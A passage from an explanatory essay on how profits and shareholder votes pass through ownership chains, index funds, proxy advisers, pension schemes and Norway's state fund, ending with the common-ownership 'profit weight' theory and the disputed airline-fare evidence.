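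Naked Capitalism's *Study Asserts World's Stocks Controlled by "Select Few"* (2011), a hostile post on a finance blog, also notes that custodians holding shares for safekeeping vote only as their clients instruct. One of the blog's contributors remarked that the ranking "looks like a list of people who *aren't* in control". The post goes too far in dismissing voting by fund managers almost entirely. Research that Vitali and colleagues cite found that the funds of one large manager, Fidelity, voted against company management 33% of the time, and that 11 others did so more than 60% of the time on average. Investors can also pressure company management in private, without voting.

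Vitali and colleagues claimed less than their critics sometimes suggest. They wrote that the top holders were in a position to exert considerable control, and that no study had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. But a measure of potential control still has to identify who could exercise it. The criticism about clients' shares and custodians is convincing on this point, and it applies to many of the top-ranked holders.

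Later work points to more concentration, at least among intermediaries. *The architecture of power* follows the global network from 2007 to 2012 with a different index and finds control becoming concentrated among large institutional investors, especially index funds. Mizuno and colleagues, who traced control past the asset managers to their own shareholders, ranked the governments of China and Norway highest for 2016. In the ranking by Vitali and colleagues, governments and individuals appear only further down. Much of the disagreement comes from a choice that more data will not settle, which is whether to credit control to an intermediary or to its owners.

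### Three ways to count once

An analyst can remove double counting by crediting only final holders, crediting each layer only with what it adds, or reporting a single layer. The call-centre chain shows how the results, in millions of pounds, differ.

| Method | Subsidiary | Parent | Fund | Members | Founder | Unnamed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 25 | 35 | 340 |
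| Final holders only | – | – | – | 40 | 25 | 35 | 100 |
| Net additions | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Parent's shareholders only | – | – | 40 | – | 25 | 35 | 100 |

Counting final holders is the natural method for income, and with the product rule the total always adds up. The method needs ownership records that reach people, which exist for some economies. In *COVID-19 and Company Knowledge Graphs*, Bellomarini, Benedetti and colleagues (2020) describe a Bank of Italy network of unlisted companies with almost seven million members, two-thirds of them people. They calculate dividend rights separately from majority voting control, which is wise because counting final holders doesn't show who casts the votes.

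Net additions work the way national accounts do when they add up what each business contributes instead of its total sales. For sales, all £100 million arises in the subsidiary. For influence, the method would credit each decision to whoever settled it. The subsidiary's managers might settle 80 out of 100 decisions, the parent's executives 15, the founder 4 and the fund 1. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to what a measure of influence should show, because an organization that merely passes on an instruction gets no credit for it. It is also the hardest to carry out, because ownership records don't show where a decision was made, and the method needs a way to divide the credit when the founder proposes a closure and the executives choose the site.

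Reporting one layer at a time needs the least information, but chains differ in length, so "the third layer" may be a person in one chain and a bank in another. It is better to draw a line through the network that every chain crosses exactly once. The parent's shareholders form such a line because the fund, the founder and the unnamed holders cover the whole company without overlapping. A loop would cross the line repeatedly, so one has to treat the companies in it as a single body and draw the line above them.

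A sensible account of human influence would report income by final holder and votes by whoever decides how to cast them, in separate columns. Where there is evidence about particular decisions, net additions can replace the votes column.

### The unattributed remainder

With any method, some of the total may not be traceable to a person. In the call-centre example, 35% of the parent belongs to unidentified shareholders. One option is to drop them and scale up the rest. Glattfelder and Battiston did this when the recorded stakes in a company came to less than 100%, reasoning that missing stakes are nearly always very small.

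Small missing stakes can add up to a large share. Scaling up the known 65% of the parent to 100% would turn the fund's 40% into 61.5% and the founder's 25% into 38.5%. Under the threshold rule, the fund would then count as controlling a company in which it has no majority. Scaling also implicitly assumes that the unnamed holders would have voted exactly as the named ones did. Reporting the unattributed 35% on a separate line avoids both errors.

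Better data would shrink that line, because the missing shareholders exist. Other parts of the remainder would exist even with perfect records. For example, the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI Group, and that stake has no final holder because nobody owns a share of the foundation. An account should report these two kinds of remainder separately, because combining them would make a badly documented family business look like an organization that has no owner.

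A group of companies can own most of itself. Suppose four companies each have £100 million of real assets and own 20% of each of the other three. The group then holds 60% of every company, and outside investors hold 40%. On paper, each company is worth £250 million and all four are worth £1 billion, although their real assets total only £400 million. The outsiders' 40% is worth £400 million, the full value of the real assets. If the group held 99% of itself, the outsiders' 1% would still be worth that much. The equations break down only at 100%, because profits would circulate within the group without reaching any outside investor. Glattfelder and Battiston note that complete self-ownership never happens in real ownership networks.

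The income account for this group therefore has no remainder. But if the four boards support each other, they control 60% of the votes at every shareholders' meeting, and the outsiders can't replace any director even when they all agree. They would need one of the other boards to vote with them. Laws that stop a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares don't help, since no company in the group is a subsidiary of another.

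Tracing the votes with the product rule would hide this. It would give the outsiders 40% of the votes directly, then 40% of the remaining 60%, and so on round the loop until the outsiders had every vote. In practice, the directors decide, and they keep their positions by appointing each other. Because the directors are people, humans still influence the group's conduct, but no owner behind 60% of the votes can tell them what to do. The account should name the directors as the decision-makers and leave the owner's column blank for those votes.

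The global core that Vitali and colleagues describe looks like such a group, since its member firms hold about three-quarters of the ownership of the core. If Faust is right about clients' shares, part of that loop exists only in voting rights. When a fund run by one bank's subsidiary holds shares in another bank, the fund's savers receive the dividends, but the subsidiary usually casts the votes.

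## Index funds and pension funds separate the money from the votes

When people own shares through a fund, the profits and the votes usually go to different places. An index fund buys shares in the companies on a published list, such as the S&P 500, which covers large American companies. Suppose a bus driver puts $10,000 into one that charges 0.04% a year, as Vanguard's Total Stock Market Index Fund does. If the shares return 7% in a year, she makes about $700 and pays about $4 in fees, so she keeps more than 99% of the return.

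A person who saves through an index fund doesn't vote the shares her money buys. The fund is the shareholder, and the asset manager that runs it normally decides how to vote. She receives almost all the income from the shares, while the manager controls the votes but has almost no claim on the profits. An ownership pyramid also separates votes from profits, but people usually build pyramids to keep control, whereas index-fund managers got their votes as a by-product of selling a cheap way to save.

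### Three firms with a quarter of the shares

The three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold more than 25% of the shares of most S&P 500 companies, according to *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026). That figure comes from research published in 2019 by the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst. *Mirror Voting* also cites a 2017 study in which the three firms together were the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies.

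Under a 50% threshold rule, the three managers would have no control. But many small shareholders don't vote, and Hu and colleagues cite a turnout of 32% for shares that individuals hold directly. Suppose the three managers hold 25% of a company's shares, other institutions hold 45% and individuals hold 30%. If all the institutions vote and individuals vote a third of their shares, the three managers cast about 31% of the votes.

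The votes of index fund managers can decide a contest for board seats. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, won three board seats against the company's wishes because the big index managers supported some of its candidates. Jonathan Macey, a law professor at Yale, discusses the index funds' part in that vote in *Mirror Voting Can Prevent Index Funds From Undermining U.S. Stock Markets* (2026) and blames such funds for weakening companies' accountability to shareholders.

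Bebchuk and Hirst think the managers usually do too little with their votes, and they trace this to the fees. Suppose a manager holds 8% of a $50 billion company, and careful research into its board would raise the company's value by 1%, or $500 million. The manager's clients gain $40 million. At a fee of 0.04%, the manager gains $16,000 a year. A rival with the same stake gains as much without paying for research, and the two compete mainly on price. Bebchuk and Hirst estimate that BlackRock spent less than $5,000 and four days of one person's time a year on oversight for every $1 billion it had in a company. Vanguard and State Street spent about half as much. Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020) summarizes this research and describes the result as a hands-off approach to executives.

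Recent voting records fit this account. In the year to June 2025, Vanguard supported 96.6% of the directors it voted on, BlackRock 94.2% and State Street 89.2%, according to *Say-on-Pay 2025 Proxy Voting Review of Large Asset Managers*. Vanguard supported none of 71 environmental proposals, BlackRock supported 3% of those it voted on, and State Street supported 8.2%. These figures don't prove that the managers are too deferential, because most director elections have only one candidate for each seat and a manager could honestly think the environmental proposals were bad.

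John Coates, of Harvard Law School, had the opposite worry. He predicted in 2018 that control of most public companies would soon be "in the hands of a dozen or fewer people", none of them elected, which he considered a serious problem of legitimacy. Both complaints can be true. A manager may have enough votes to remove a board and almost never use them, yet the board may still avoid provoking it. Some economists also worry about what happens to competition when the same three firms own large stakes in rival companies.

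The managers reply that they vote in their clients' long-term financial interest, and that voting is only part of the job. Vanguard's *2025 Investment Stewardship Annual Report* covers its conversations with companies as well as its votes. If a board drops a plan after such a conversation, the voting record won't show it. The managers' reply is plausible, but outsiders can hardly check it.

Some evidence suggests that a vote from an index fund carries less weight than other votes. When passive funds, which are mostly index funds, vote against a director, the director's chance of still being on the board three years later is 1 percentage point lower, according to *All Shareholder Votes Are Not Created Equal* (2025). When active funds, whose managers choose which shares to buy, vote against a director, that chance is 2.5 points lower. Both kinds of vote count the same at the meeting, but boards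 may take active funds more seriously because they can sell their shares, or active funds may be better at spotting directors who were going to leave anyway.

### Proxy advisers

A proxy adviser researches the items on a shareholders' meeting agenda and recommends how to vote on each one. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. Many fund managers buy their advice because even BlackRock has only about 70 people to cover thousands of companies, and smaller managers have far fewer. Some managers have started using AI tools for part of this work.

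The demand for voting recommendations comes partly from regulators. In *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), a senior official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, traces it to a 1988 letter in which the Department of Labor treated voting as part of a pension manager's duty to members. The SEC adopted a similar principle in a 2003 rule. Managers came to believe that they had to vote every share, and buying recommendations was the cheapest way to do that. American rules have been inconsistent. *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) points out that the SEC effectively stopped brokers from voting their customers' shares at their own discretion on most matters, shortly after effectively requiring fund managers to do so. In both cases the SEC was trying to protect investors from the intermediary.

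Hu and colleagues describe a second layer of delegation, in which votes pass from millions of savers to three managers and on to two advisers. This overstates the advisers' influence over the three largest managers, which have their own voting policies. It better describes a group of mutual funds whose votes follow ISS almost perfectly, a practice critics call robovoting. These funds would presumably have voted the opposite way if ISS had recommended it, so any account of influence should credit their votes to ISS.

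Other funds may vote with ISS because they agree with it, and Daly's claim that the advisers can "impose their views" on much of the market doesn't account for this. Investors can also follow a company's management automatically. Hu and colleagues report that on items where management and ISS disagree, more investors consistently side with management than with ISS. The SEC has imposed only one penalty for robovoting, on an adviser that backed management on every item at more than 200 meetings.

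### Pass-through voting

In ECGI's account of a 2026 conference, *2026 Global Corporate Governance Colloquium* (2026), the law professor Dorothy Lund says the three big fund managers face an "impossible choice", because some critics want them to oversee companies more closely and others accuse them of activism. Since 2022, all three have responded by offering some of the votes to their investors.

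With pass-through voting, a fund casts its votes according to preferences that its investors state. Nobody sends the bus driver hundreds of ballots. At Vanguard, the process works like this:

1. She picks a voting policy from a short menu. One policy follows the company's board, for example, and another gives more weight to environmental and social issues.
2. Vanguard works out what fraction of the fund belongs to the people who chose each policy.
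3. At each company's meeting, the fund divides its votes in those proportions.
4. For everyone who has not chosen a policy, Vanguard decides how to vote.

By 31 July 2026, 507,000 investors with $151.3 billion in the funds had chosen a policy, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*. A year earlier, 82,000 investors with $9 billion had done so. Vanguard (2026) puts the eligible total at about $4 trillion, so the investors who had chosen a policy by July hold just under 4% of it. Vanguard also says about 22 million people were eligible in April, so these investors make up slightly more than 2% of that number.

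By value, 38% of the choices went to the policy that follows the company's board and 28% to the policy that Vanguard's funds already use. The adviser Egan-Jones's policy, focused on investors' wealth, got 22%, an environmental and social policy from Glass Lewis got 12%, and mirror voting got 1%.

Investors who chose the funds' own policy get the same vote as if they had done nothing. If the eligible funds own 8% of a company, the investors who chose any policy account for about 0.3% of the company's votes, and those who chose a policy other than the funds' own account for about 0.2%.

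Three years earlier, 45% had gone to the environmental and social policy and 17% to the policy that follows the board. Vanguard has since added funds and changed the menu, so the shift may reflect different people joining rather than participants changing their minds. *The Proxy Voting Choice Revolution* (Brav, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied an earlier stage of the programme and found that most participants chose policies favourable to management. By their calculation, as Hu and colleagues report it, two shareholder proposals that passed in 2024 would have failed if all indexed money had followed the participants' choices.

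Institutions are more interested than individuals in influencing how funds vote. Clients with about a quarter of the eligible institutional money at BlackRock had joined its programme, while fewer than 5% of the individual accounts it invited had done so. But institutions don't always pass the choice on to their members. Nearly 80 employers and other sponsors of retirement plans take part in Vanguard's programme, and they make the choice on behalf of more than a million members.

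Most votes therefore follow the default. Schellekens and Fernandez, writing about Dutch companies, describe a "silent mass" of small investors whose inaction adds to the influence of American managers. Even someone who does choose can pick only a general policy. The bus driver can tell the fund to vote as the board recommends, but she can't tell it to oppose closing a particular depot.

### Mirror voting and the new SEC guidance

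With mirror voting, a fund casts its votes in the same proportions as the company's other shareholders. This takes the decision away from the manager without asking savers to do anything:

1. The index funds' shares are left out of the first count.
2. The manager finds what percentage of the other votes are for and against a proposal.
3. The fund splits its own votes by the same percentages.

Hu and colleagues give an example with 10 million votes, 3 million of which belong to index funds. The other shareholders cast 2.8 million votes for a director and 4.2 million against. The index funds cast 2.7 million for and 0.3 million against, so the director wins with 55%. If the index funds had split their votes in the same proportion as the other shareholders, they would have cast 1.2 million for the director and 1.8 million against, and the director would have lost with 40%.

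Bloomberg (2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that new SEC guidance allows managers and their clients to agree on either method. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* also allows a manager and a client with a passive strategy to agree that the manager won't vote at all, will always vote "abstain", or will vote only on certain matters, such as mergers. The manager must explain the arrangement fully, and the client must give informed consent.

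The guidance doesn't require anyone to stop voting. If a contract gives a manager control of investment decisions but doesn't mention votes, the SEC still treats the manager as having authority to cast them.

An index fund manager's client is the fund itself, and the fund's board can decide what the manager has authority to do. The bus driver isn't the client in this sense, so the fund could stop voting without asking her.

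### Who gains when index funds do not vote

Suppose index funds hold 25 of a company's 100 votes. Of the other 75, 45 favour a proposal and 30 oppose it. Some voting rules count only yes and no votes. Others require a majority of all the votes present at the meeting, so an abstention has the same effect as a no.

| What the index funds do | For | Against | Abstain | Support if only yes and no count | Support if abstentions count |
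|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Vote against | 45 | 55 | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| Stay away | 45 | 30 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Vote "abstain" | 45 | 30 | 25 | 60% | 45% |
| Mirror the others | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 60% |

A fund that votes "abstain" to stay neutral can therefore defeat a proposal that most other shareholders support. About 15% of the items Hu and colleagues studied used the rule that counts abstentions.

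Whether index funds don't vote or mirror the other shareholders' votes, the percentages are the same, and the funds' voting weight goes to the other voters in proportion to their holdings. This mostly benefits large holders. If index funds have 30% of a company and a founder has 36%, the index funds and the remaining shareholders can together outvote her. If the index funds mirror the others or don't vote, she has 36 of the 70 votes that decide the outcome, or 51.4%, and wins every simple-majority vote. A guaranteed majority in this company then takes just over 35% of the shares instead of just over 50%.

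Staying away and mirroring have different effects when few shareholders turn up. Suppose a company with 100 votes needs a quorum of 50 for a valid meeting. Index funds hold 30 votes, and only 25 others are present, of which 13 favour a proposal. If the index funds stay away, there is no valid meeting. If they mirror the other votes, 55 are present and the proposal passes, although only 13 of the votes for it came from shareholders who had formed a view of it. Partly for this reason, Atkinson and Macey (2026) argue in *Mirroring the Market* that mirror voting is not neutral, although Macey supports it as a reform.

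Hu and colleagues tested these rules on votes at American companies from 2005 to 2025. In the abstract of a later version of their paper, they report that mirror voting would have changed fewer than half a percent of the results, and possibly far fewer depending on the method. Copying management or a proxy adviser would have had significant effects, especially on contentious items. The SEC cites the September version's estimate that about 3% of meetings would have lacked a quorum if index funds had not taken part.

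The June version found that mirroring would have changed only 12 of 644,954 results, a more striking figure that people are likely to keep quoting. But its method assumed that index funds had voted in the same proportions as the meeting as a whole. If that were true, the other shareholders must have voted in those proportions too, and copying them could hardly change anything. The 12 cases came from the treatment of abstentions and disappeared when the calculation made the funds vote on every item. The later version refines the counting method, and its looser estimate is more believable.

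Even a correct count of changed results would understate how much power shifts. Most company votes aren't close, so almost any rule would leave their results unchanged. The founder with 36% might win the same votes as before but no longer need to worry about what the index funds think. People would also change their behaviour. For example, an activist might buy more shares if each one also steered part of the index funds' block. Hu and colleagues say they don't model such responses, which Lund and Talley study in *House of Mirrors* (2026).

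None of this gives the bus driver any influence. When an index fund doesn't vote, or copies how the other shareholders vote, her part of the vote goes to those shareholders, who may want the opposite of what she wants.

### What a pension fund member owns

A pension fund adds another layer, and the kind of pension determines whether the member keeps the right to income from the shares. In a defined-contribution scheme like the nurse's, each member has a pot of savings and takes the investment gains and losses. If the shares rise by 10%, so does her pot, apart from fees.

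A defined-benefit scheme promises each member a pension based on salary and years of service. If a surveyor is due £12,000 a year, he is still due £12,000 when the fund's shares rise or fall by 10%. He has no share of the portfolio to multiply down a chain of ownership, and dividing the fund's investments among its members would credit him with profits he will never receive. Most of the gains and losses belong to the employer, and pass to its shareholders if it is a company or to taxpayers if it is a public body. The surveyor has a stake in the investments mainly if the employer fails while the fund is short of money.

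The surveyor may still have some say. Trustees run many British schemes, and members normally have a right to nominate at least a third of them. Dutch industry-wide funds have representatives of employers, workers and pensioners on their boards. He can therefore have some control without any share of the income, which is the reverse of the bus driver's position. That control is weak, because a trustee must act in the interests of everyone in the scheme and can't simply follow the wishes of the members who nominated her.

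A pension scheme's trustees give each asset manager they hire a mandate, a contract that sets out what to buy, what return to aim for and what fee to charge. If the scheme owns the shares directly, the trustees can keep the votes or tell the manager how to cast them. If the scheme buys units in a fund that the manager runs for many clients, the fund owns the shares, and the manager normally votes them unless it offers pass-through voting.

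Some schemes go further and hand much of the day-to-day running of their investments, often including the choice of other managers, to a fiduciary manager. Stapleton (2026) reports in *British Coal scheme appoints BlackRock for £8bn fiduciary management brief* that the British Coal Staff Superannuation Scheme, a defined-benefit scheme, appointed BlackRock to this role in July 2026 in a deal covering £8 billion. The trustees remain legally responsible but make fewer decisions themselves.

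### Leaving a manager

A pension fund that dislikes how its manager behaves can take its money elsewhere. PFZW, the Dutch fund for health and welfare workers, oversees about €250 billion. In 2025 it ended a €14.5 billion mandate with BlackRock and moved to eight other managers for a share portfolio of about €50 billion, according to Bloomberg's *BlackRock Loses $17 Billion Mandate at Dutch Pension Fund* (2025).

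PFZW already decided how to vote its own shares before it dropped BlackRock, but BlackRock voted other clients' shares in the same companies, sometimes on the opposite side. ESG Post's *Dutch pension fund PFZW drops BlackRock in sustainability drive* reports that an expert at PGGM, which manages PFZW's investments, said the fund wanted to avoid its votes conflicting with those of its managers.

The timing makes it doubtful that PFZW had 14.5 billion euros' worth of influence over BlackRock. PFZW was also switching to a more active strategy with fewer companies. ESG Today's *BlackRock, LGIM Lose $34 Billion in Mandates from Dutch Pension Funds* reports that PFZW had finished selecting managers for the new mandates in the first half of 2024. BlackRock did not leave a large climate alliance until January 2025. Two other managers, LGIM and AQR, also lost their share mandates, IPE reports. Disagreement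 over voting was one reason for the change, but PFZW might have left BlackRock without it.

Two smaller Dutch funds have since left BlackRock. PME withdrew €5 billion in December 2025, and a fund for recreation workers moved €450 million in August 2026. A board member of the second fund called its move a business decision and said the controversies over BlackRock's environmental and social record "were not decisive", according to Common Dreams' *Dutch Pension Fund Pulls Nearly Half a Billion Euros* (2026).

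Another Dutch fund, the construction workers' BpfBouw, has instead chosen BlackRock as its preferred candidate to manage almost €70 billion, Bloomberg's *Unbefriedigende Renditen* reports. That is more than three times what the other three funds withdrew. Showing that leaving changed BlackRock's conduct would require evidence that it voted differently afterwards, or that it would have moved further from the Dutch funds' wishes if they had stayed.

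Only some of the people in the chain can threaten to leave. PFZW's board can dismiss a manager, but a Dutch nurse in the scheme usually can't take her pension elsewhere while she keeps her job.

### Norway's state fund

The chain from a Norwegian citizen to a company is even longer. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which doesn't pay pensions despite its name, invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares.

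Citizens elect the parliament, which passes the law that governs the fund. The Ministry of Finance sets the fund's mandate and appoints Norges Bank, the central bank, to manage the fund. The bank's executive board oversees an investment unit, which buys the shares and votes at company meetings. The chain continues through each company's board, its managers and any subsidiaries.

The income goes to the state. Governments aim to spend about 3% of the fund's value a year on average, through the national budget. If a company makes a profit of £100 million and the fund owns 1.5% of it, the fund's share is £1.5 million, or about 27p for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. But no citizen can claim her 27p or sell her part of the fund, and parliament decides how to spend the money.

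The pension fund differs from an index fund in who controls its votes, because its own staff cast most of them and answer to public bodies. Parliament can change the fund's conduct, and in November 2025 it paused the exclusion of companies on ethical grounds while the government reviewed the rules. An individual citizen has much less influence, because she chooses a party for its position on taxes, hospitals and many other issues, and the fund's votes at foreign companies rarely decide an election.

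Even a vote that is passed accurately through all these layers may not change the outcome. The same month, the fund voted its stake of about 1.1% in Tesla against a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, but the package passed with more than 75% of the votes cast.

Mizuno and colleagues ranked Norway's government near the top for potential control and treated it as the end of the chain. This is reasonable for a ranking of shareholders, but it leaves out the step from the government to its citizens. Dividing the government's score by the population to fill that gap would credit each citizen with more control than any citizen has.

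### One saver's chain

The nurse's chain shows where the money and the votes go at each layer. She owns two millionths of her pension fund, which has a 0.5% stake in the parent company. Suppose the parent is worth £2 billion and its only business is its call-centre subsidiary. If the subsidiary makes £100 million and the companies pay all of it out, the fund's £10 million stake earns £500,000. A manager that charges 0.04% of the stake's value takes £4,000 of those earnings.

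Every £1 million of profit in the table is 1% of the total. The last four columns show who decides how to cast the parent's votes under four arrangements, assuming that all the other shareholders vote and, in the third arrangement, that every member chooses a policy.

| Layer | Profit received | Manager decides | Trustees decide | Members choose policies | Mirror voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
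| Nurse | 99p | 0% | 0% | 0.000001% | 0% |
| Other members | £495,999 | 0% | 0% | Just under 0.5% | 0% |
| Trustees | £0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Asset manager | £4,000 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Parent's other shareholders | £99.5 million | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |

The money column is the same under all four arrangements. The manager keeps less than 1% of what the stake earns, but under the usual arrangement it casts all of the stake's votes. It probably votes on behalf of other clients too, so it could cast many times more than 0.5% of the votes at the meeting.

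Only the third arrangement gives the nurse a share of the votes that matches her share of the income, and it depends on members taking part. If they took part at the same rate as Vanguard's investors, measured by the value of their holdings, they would direct about 0.02% of the parent's votes, and whoever set the default would control the other 0.48%.

One layer down, the parent's directors cast every vote in the subsidiary, although as directors they receive none of its profit. The members of the nurse's fund would have no vote on the call centre even if every one of them chose a policy.

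## Common ownership of competing firms

The asset manager in the nurse's chain probably also holds shares in competitors of the company that runs her call centre. Economists call this common ownership, and some think it makes companies compete less, even if no owner asks them to.

Suppose two airlines, Avon and Brent, fly the same route, and Avon's managers are considering a fare cut. It would add £10 million to Avon's profit, mostly by taking passengers from Brent, and cost Brent £12 million. Someone who owns shares only in Avon wants the cut. A fund with 10% of each airline would gain £1 million on its Avon shares and lose £1.2 million on its Brent shares, so it is better off if Avon doesn't cut fares.

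The fund doesn't have to tell Avon this. Avon's managers know who their big shareholders are, and may see little reason to start a fare war that would lose those shareholders money. Their pay may also depend less on beating Brent than it would if their owners held only Avon. The economists Ederer and Tecu stress that the theory doesn't require explicit coordination or collusion, because common ownership by itself might align the incentives of competing companies.

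### The profit weight

A profit weight is the value a company places on £1 of a rival's profit, relative to £1 of its own. Avon ignores Brent's profit at a weight of 0 and treats it as its own at a weight of 1, as it would after a merger. *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) sets out the standard way to calculate the weight, building on earlier work by Julio Rotemberg.

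Let A and B be the two airlines' profits, and let *aₛ* and *bₛ* be the fractions of Avon and Brent that investor *s* owns. Her income from the two is:

vₛ = aₛA + bₛB

Shareholders with different portfolios want different things, so the theory assumes that Avon's managers give each investor's income a control weight, *wₛ*, and maximize the total:

Σ wₛvₛ = (Σ wₛaₛ)A + (Σ wₛbₛ)B

Dividing by the number in front of A doesn't change which decision is best, and leaves A + kB, where

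k = Σ wₛbₛ / Σ wₛaₛ

This *k* is Avon's profit weight on Brent. The algebra is uncontroversial, but researchers must choose the control weights. Most assume proportional control, which sets each investor's control weight equal to her stake in the company, so that k = Σ aₛbₛ / Σ aₛ². In *Common Ownership in America*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) warn that they know of no formal model of shareholder voting that produces this assumption.

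Now suppose the fund holds 10% of both airlines, an investor named Rosa holds 20% of Avon and none of Brent, and all other holdings are negligible. The top of the fraction is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and the bottom is 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.05, so Avon's weight on Brent is 0.2. The fare cut is then worth £10 million − 0.2 × £12 million = £7.6 million to Avon, so Avon goes ahead with it.

Brent's weight on Avon is 1 because the fund is Brent's only large shareholder. The same stakes therefore make Brent compete much less aggressively than Avon.

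### How a 10% holder gets full control

If Rosa sells her shares to thousands of small investors who own nothing in Brent, the denominator falls to 0.01 and Avon's weight on Brent rises from 0.2 to 1. Avon now values the fare cut at minus £2 million and drops it. People who would gain from the cut still own 90% of Avon, as they did before the sale, but the formula now gives a 10% holder full control.

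This happens because the formula squares each stake. A small shareholder gets little weight because she has few votes, and that weight is reduced again because she has little money at risk. If 900,000 people each own 0.0001% of Avon, their squared stakes add up to 0.0000009, compared with 0.01 for the fund. The result would be the same if the fund owned 1% of each airline.

Dispersing the common owners has the opposite effect. Suppose Rosa keeps her 20%, but ten identical funds hold 1% of each airline instead of one fund holding 10%. Avon's weight on Brent falls from 0.2 to about 0.02, although investors who would rather Avon didn't compete still own the same fraction of its shares. *A Nash in Nash model of corporate control and oligopolistic competition* credits this objection to several earlier papers and accepts that the effect is reasonable up to a point. If Avon's small shareholders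 never vote, its managers may well listen mainly to a fund that holds 10%, but the formula goes too far by making this an absolute rule.

The obvious fix is to change the control weights, and Backus and his co-authors try making them proportional to a power of each stake, so that a higher power gives the largest holders more control. This changes Avon's weight while Rosa is there, but not after she leaves, because the fund is then the only holder large enough to count.

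Another approach is to average the weight each shareholder would want Avon to give Brent's interests. The fund would choose 1 and everyone else would choose 0. Shareholders can be counted in proportion to their votes or to their Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a voter is pivotal.

| How shareholders count | Avon's weight with Rosa | Avon's weight without Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of stake | 0.26 | 1 |
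| Stake (proportional control) | 0.20 | 1 |
| Square of stake | 0.11 | 1 |
| Cube of stake | 0.06 | 1 |
| Average preference, by votes | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average preference, by Shapley-Shubik index | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Averaging gives more sensible answers here but fails in other cases. Suppose someone who owns half of Brent buys a single Avon share. They would want Avon to favour Brent enormously, and an average by votes would raise the weight Avon gives Brent by 0.5 because of that one share. The *Nash in Nash* paper instead models control as the outcome of bargaining. This better describes what large shareholders do, but it requires assumptions about bargaining strength, which share registers don't record.

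In *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019), O'Brien, one of the two economists behind the original formula, still calls knowledge about how ownership translates into control "unsettled".

### Airline fares

The policy argument began with a study of airlines. In *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu tracked fares on US routes from 2001 to 2014 and compared fares on the same route as the ownership of its airlines changed. They estimated that fares were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners. They also examined BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays' asset management business, which combined two sets of airline shares for reasons unrelated to any particular route. Fares rose more on routes where the deal was expected to increase common ownership more.

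They measured common ownership on a route with an index that multiplies each profit weight by the market shares of the two airlines and adds the results. If Avon and Brent each carry half the passengers, and their weights on each other are 0.2 and 1, the index is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 0.30. If Avon grows to 80% of the route, the index falls to 0.8 × 0.2 × 1.2, or 0.19, even though the ownership of both airlines stays the same.

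The index can therefore move with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. A new low-cost rival, for example, changes both fares and market shares. O'Brien and Waehrer (2017), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, argue that a regression of prices on this index is likely to show a relationship even if common ownership has no effect, and that the statistical remedies researchers had tried did not fix this.

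Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) found this problem when they reanalysed the airline data. The link between the index and fares came from the market shares in the index, not from the parts that measure ownership and control. The results also depended on assumptions about who controlled airlines during bankruptcy, and several large American carriers went bankrupt in those years. The paper's title, *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-competitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, is stronger than a reanalysis can support, since failing to find an effect with a poor index doesn't prove there is none. But the 3% to 7% figure should no longer count as an established effect of index funds on fares.

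### What the weights predict for the whole economy

Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson instead calculated the profit weight for every pair of companies in the S&P 500, leaving out those with controlling shareholders or unequal voting rights, and asked what would follow if companies actually gave each other's profits that weight. Under proportional control, the average weight rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. In the later years, the average hardly depended on the power to which they raised the stakes, although the weights for individual pairs can depend on it.

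Much of the rise came before BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street were large. The average had already reached 0.5 by 1999, when the three together held about 6% of a typical company, compared with 21% in 2017. Backus and colleagues attribute most of the increase to investors of all kinds holding more similar portfolios. They calculate that splitting BlackRock and Vanguard in half would have lowered the 2017 average only to about 0.62.

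They then simulated an industry of eight identical companies that applied these weights when setting prices. The simulated markup, the amount by which price exceeds cost, rose from 21% in 1980 to 56% in 2017. Another group of economists had estimated a similar rise in actual markups, from 21% to 61%, but with different timing. Actual markups rose substantially in the 1980s, while most of the simulated increase came after 2010.

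Some of the other implications are hard to believe:

- More than 10% of S&P 500 companies would have had an incentive to give profits away to, or take them from, another company, because one weight in the pair was above 1. Backus and colleagues call this "implausibly strong", and it depends heavily on the choice of control weights.
- Companies popular with small investors would be among the gentlest competitors, because the formula disregards those investors. PepsiCo, which owns Quaker Oats, would go easy on Kellogg's.
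- Mergers would raise prices less than standard forecasts suggest, because the merging companies would already have been treating much of each other's profit as their own. The evidence they cite doesn't show this.

These results count against the strict theory, in which companies faithfully maximize their shareholders' combined portfolios. A weaker version could still be true. Backus and colleagues think the incentives may weaken between the final owners and the asset manager, and again between the asset manager and the people who set prices. For example, a pricing analyst at Avon may not know who owns Brent.

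Some evidence suggests that investors themselves consider their holdings in more than one company. Backus and his co-authors cite a 2008 study by Matvos and Ostrovsky, which found that institutions that owned shares in both companies in a merger tended to support it even when the buyer was overpaying, since they got the money back through their shares in the target. But shareholders vote on mergers and not on fare cuts, so the study is little help in judging whether common ownership affects prices.

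### Managers' pay

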